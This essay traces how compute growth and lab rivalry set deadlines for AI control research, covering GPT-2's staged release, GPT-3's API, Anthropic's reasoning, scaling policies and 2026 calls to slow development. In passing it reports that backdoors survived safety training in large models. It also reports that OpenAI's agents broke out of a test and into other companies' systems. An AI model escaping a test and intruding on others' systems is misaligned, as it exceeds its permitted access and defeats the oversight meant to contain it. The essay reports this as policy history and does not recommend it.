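Suppose that existing methods of control stop working once a training run uses 1,000 times as much compute as today's largest. Nobody knows the real threshold, but how soon developers would reach this one depends on how fast compute grows. If the compute in the largest runs doubles every 3.4 months, as OpenAI reported in 2018, they reach it in under three years. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2020, they need a little over four. If budgets stayed flat and developers waited for chips to improve at the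 pace of Moore's law, they would need about 20.

Research on control has no such timetable. A company can buy ten times as many chips and use a scaling law to estimate the resulting loss, but it can't calculate how many researchers or years it would take to find a reliable way to check a model's aims. If that work takes ten years, it will be finished in time only in the slowest of these cases. The overhang made the problem worse, because the money for a sudden jump already existed in 2020.

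Rivalry makes the deadline hard to postpone. Two laboratories may both prefer to go slowly, but if only one slows down, it loses customers and influence, and the other reaches the dangerous level anyway, so each has a reason to keep going whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) made the same comparison. The deadline then depends on the fastest developer with enough money, however careful the others are.

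The argument is weaker if progress is gradual, because researchers can learn from the failures of one model before anyone builds a much stronger one. It is also weaker if AI systems can do much of the safety research, although the same systems would also speed up work on capabilities.

### What OpenAI staff said at the time

Both parts of this argument had been published separately before GPT-2. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei co-wrote in 2016, described research problems concerning accidents such as reward hacking and harmful side effects, but did not forecast when anyone would need the answers. In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI feared that the last stage of building AGI would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did.

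When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it quoted a different part of the Charter, which said that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. The dangers it described were forms of misuse. But it also recognized that the technology would be hard to restrain, because the methods were so central to the field that nobody could control research on them "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole", and OpenAI did not propose doing that.

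Three members of OpenAI's policy staff gave an interview the same day, in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. Miles Brundage said that other researchers had withheld results before, but that OpenAI had done so explicitly because of misuse and had explained itself in order to start a debate. Clark compared the announcement to a manufacturer telling the press that its new lawn mower leaks a little oil.

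Brundage also connected the decision to more distant dangers. Brundage thought people exaggerated the divide between short-term and long-term concerns, because both called for publication norms, ways to avoid collective action problems and possibly management of computing power. But Brundage saw growing evidence of "a more sort of gradual world", a calmer view than the one behind the argument about deadlines. Clark did worry about arms races, but gave a military example, in which the United States and China build swarms of autonomous drones.

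A year later, Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, reported that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half expected it within 15 years. The estimates varied widely and the vote was mostly a way to bond, so the result is only a rough guide to their beliefs. Hao also reported that OpenAI aimed to build AGI first so that it could make the technology safe and spread the benefits. That aim makes sense if a less careful rival would otherwise get there first, but it also adds a competitor to the race.

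Later accounts are more definite. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that many of its staff had thought very rapid progress likely ever since the discovery of scaling laws, though it recalled that in 2019 logical reasoning, long-term memory and several other abilities had looked like possible "walls". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that the founders had left OpenAI because they were not convinced it was serious about getting the technology right. Both are recollections by people whose company depends on the argument. The documents from 2018 to 2020 confirm that OpenAI worried about a race and misuse, but they do not show that anyone there thought GPT-2 itself was hard to control.

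### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI at first published only the smallest of the four models. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the largest, but hoped to limit how many did and give people time to discuss the consequences. In May 2019 it adopted a "staged release", in which it planned to publish the larger models one at a time and study the effects of each before releasing the next. It also shared the two largest models privately with selected researchers.

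The table gives the parameter counts that OpenAI used later, which are slightly higher than the original ones.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's main reasons for releasing the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Monitoring had found useful applications and no malicious ones |
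| November | 1,558 million | The text was only slightly more convincing than the previous model's, and there was still no strong evidence of misuse |

Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI explained the approach in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). They had time between releases to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew, and four outside groups studied particular risks.

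At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed the model's news articles. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the best samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure does not describe the model's average output. In a later survey, readers rated the credibility of the three larger models' text at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model.

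A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies: white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. This showed that misuse was possible, but not that any extremist group wanted to try it. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas studied whether fine-tuning made GPT-2's text harder to detect.

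OpenAI's detector recognized about 95% of the full model's text. Suppose one post in a hundred comes from a machine and the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human posts. Among 10,000 posts, it would flag 95 machine-written ones and 495 human ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%, and expected larger models to be harder to detect.

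Other laboratories followed OpenAI's example for a while. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, declined to release the largest GPT-2, and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of a similar model called Grover. But by August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. Withholding the model could therefore delay its spread by only a few months.

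### The verdict on staged release

Some observers thought even a short delay was worthwhile. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* pointed out that fake news had never needed to be convincing or consistent, so GPT-2's lapses would not make it harmless.

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) collected a range of reactions. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2 after finishing a master's degree at Brown University, argued that withholding the model hindered work on defences more than it hindered replication, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the work was too easy to copy for a staged release to help much, but valued the precedent. Clark also justified the release as a precedent. He argued that if researchers ever built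 AGI, they would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was producing one because none existed.

The staged release did not rehearse the hard part of controlling a dangerous model. OpenAI could watch for misuse after each release because the harm would come from people and would probably be visible and limited. If a model were dangerous in itself, its developer would have to find that out before release, or even before training finished, and releasing it in cautious stages would not help with that.

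Clark returned to the decision in 2024, by which time a model like GPT-2 cost about $20 to train. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, Clark wrote that forecasts of AI risks based on a good understanding of the technology would come true at some point, but that "we have a poor record" of judging when, on what scale and how severely. Clark considered this a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify current policy, and warned that governments seldom give back powers they are given. Clark still agreed with one recommendation from 2019, that governments should systematically measure the progress and effects of AI.

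This criticism also applies to the argument about control. That argument depends on timing, and the people who made it had misjudged the timing of a much simpler danger.

### GPT-3 behind a paid interface

OpenAI never published GPT-3's parameters. In June 2020 it began offering the model as a paid service, at first only to people it approved. Customers sent prompts to OpenAI's computers and received the model's text. OpenAI's stated reasons were that the income would pay for research, that few companies could run such a large model themselves, and that it could cut off harmful users. In September it exclusively licensed the model itself to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before.

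A paid interface has a practical advantage over staged release because the developer can reverse its decision. Once OpenAI had published GPT-2, anyone could keep a copy. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through a paid interface, so it could monitor requests, add filters and withdraw access. These controls help with misuse and allow some oversight, but they do nothing to make the model pursue the right aims. The interface also gave OpenAI an income that would grow as its models improved, which was another reason to build larger ones.

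### Why Anthropic builds leading models

Several of the people behind the scaling laws and GPT-3 left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. They chose to build a company that trains its own models, rather than an institute that studies other companies' models, because they believed that safety research needs models at or near the frontier, meaning the most capable that anyone has.

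Anthropic gave several reasons in 2023 for working with large models. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only with capable models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also have to learn how each method's results change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work with large models could provide convincing evidence of the danger.

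Experiments since GPT-3 support much of this. The alignment tax shrank as models grew, while planted backdoors survived safety training best in the largest models. Nobody could have learned either from small models alone. But this supports having access to leading models, which does not require owning a company that sells them. METR and Britain's AI Security Institute have tested such models from outside. Anthropic answered that research is not enough, and an organisation must also know how to put the results into real systems quickly. Outside testers have also had to rely on developers for access and information.

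Anthropic acknowledged that safety-motivated work might speed up the release of dangerous technology. It generally did not publish research on making models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research and held off releasing it until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

### The charge of speeding up the race

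Critics see a contradiction in this history. People who feared a race published the formulas that made larger models look like a safe investment, then led the training of GPT-3, and later founded another competitor. Even their safety work helped to sell the technology, because learning from human feedback made language models pleasant to use. Anthropic noted that people in the field still argued over whether such a profitable method had "really" been safety research. The company believed it had, because later safety techniques built on the method.

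The founders have a partial defence, because the race began with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released after they had left. Anthropic kept Claude private in 2022 and the race began anyway, which supports the view that one company's restraint achieves little. But ChatGPT relied on large-scale pretraining and human feedback, and the founders had helped to develop both.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) replies more broadly that giving up the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tried to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. Nobody can check what would have happened without Anthropic, but one can check whether its rivals copied its safety practices and kept to them.

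The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, rejects even careful development of leading AI systems. Clark reported in a newsletter in 2024 that its goal was to persuade the major powers to shut down this development worldwide. If nobody can make such systems safe, a careful developer only helps bring disaster closer.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition. It was preparing to go public and had just made a profit for two quarters in a row. Karpf did not think the industry should police itself, and his objection does not depend on any view about extinction. Anthropic's success had also changed the meaning of its early caution. Waiting to release a model until it is close to the best public one restrains a company only while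 it is behind. Once the company leads, each of its releases raises the standard that others try to match.

### Capability thresholds

In 2023 Anthropic planned to promise that it would develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and that an independent organisation would evaluate its models. Such a promise directly addresses the argument about deadlines, because it makes the pace of development depend on meeting those standards. The best evidence for a race to the top is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within nine months of Anthropic publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy that September.

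Competition then weakened the promises. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind, and moved towards public goals and regular risk reports. The remaining thresholds are also hard to apply, as METR's disagreement with Anthropic over automated AI research shows.

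### The campaign to slow down

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported that in June Anthropic, itself a developer of leading models, proposed a globally coordinated agreement to slow or temporarily pause the development of new ones. Anthropic thought these models might soon improve themselves without human oversight. Clark co-wrote the proposal, though two years earlier he had listed a temporary worldwide shutdown among the policy ideas he increasingly disagreed with.

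Axios reported that OpenAI paused its own training in July, after its agents had broken out of a test and into other companies' systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

A week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of the leading companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The text, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, described almost exactly a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" and the world had no tools for slowing everyone at once. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but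 did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a common pace. On 12 September, Amodei wrote that developers had to slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", partly because progress had sped up drastically since the summer. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). At the White House on 29 September, they signed a voluntary agreement to police themselves.

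Voluntary agreements leave the dilemma in place, since any company can gain by breaking one. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore turned to legislation. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, listed the main proposals:

- mandatory risk assessments;
- independent audits;
- evaluators who work inside the laboratories;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one;
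- government power to block training runs or releases.

Amodei opposes a general pause, and the proposed wait is short. At fivefold annual growth, the compute used in the largest training runs increases by about half in 90 days. The wait would give evaluators time to examine a model before it could influence its successor, but it would not give researchers the years they might need to solve the control problem. Anthropic had also delayed releases on its own and postponed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks.

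On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may surpass people, with each company proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. This goes further than the 2019 worry because it treats oversight as a problem even when a system is aligned.

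By early December, Congress had passed no new law. Amodei's June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expected the Democrats to be more willing to act when they take control of Congress in January, but they may face opposition from the White House.

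### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to keep out competitors. Sacks argued that large laboratories can afford the fixed cost of audits and assessments, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that businesses building many small custom models cannot.

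The objection fits audits better than it fits some of the other proposals, since audits cost a small company proportionally more. A waiting period before a new model can help build the next one would hold back the leaders most and give their rivals time to catch up. Anthropic would be among the first companies held back.

The effect of the rules depends largely on which models they cover. In October, Sacks objected to a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, because it treated any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier system. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that he predicted the bill would eventually cover much smaller companies.

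Sacks was right about a fixed threshold, because many start-ups could soon afford to cross it. The threshold is about 32 times GPT-3's training compute but only a fiftieth of Grok 4's. If the largest runs of 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, a run at the threshold cost roughly $4 million to $20 million. Epoch AI's growth rates imply that this cost halves about every year.

Lawmakers could raise the threshold every year so that the rules don't cover small companies. But safety advocates point out that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Matching an existing model also gets cheaper every year, so a model below next year's threshold could have the same abilities as models the rules cover this year.
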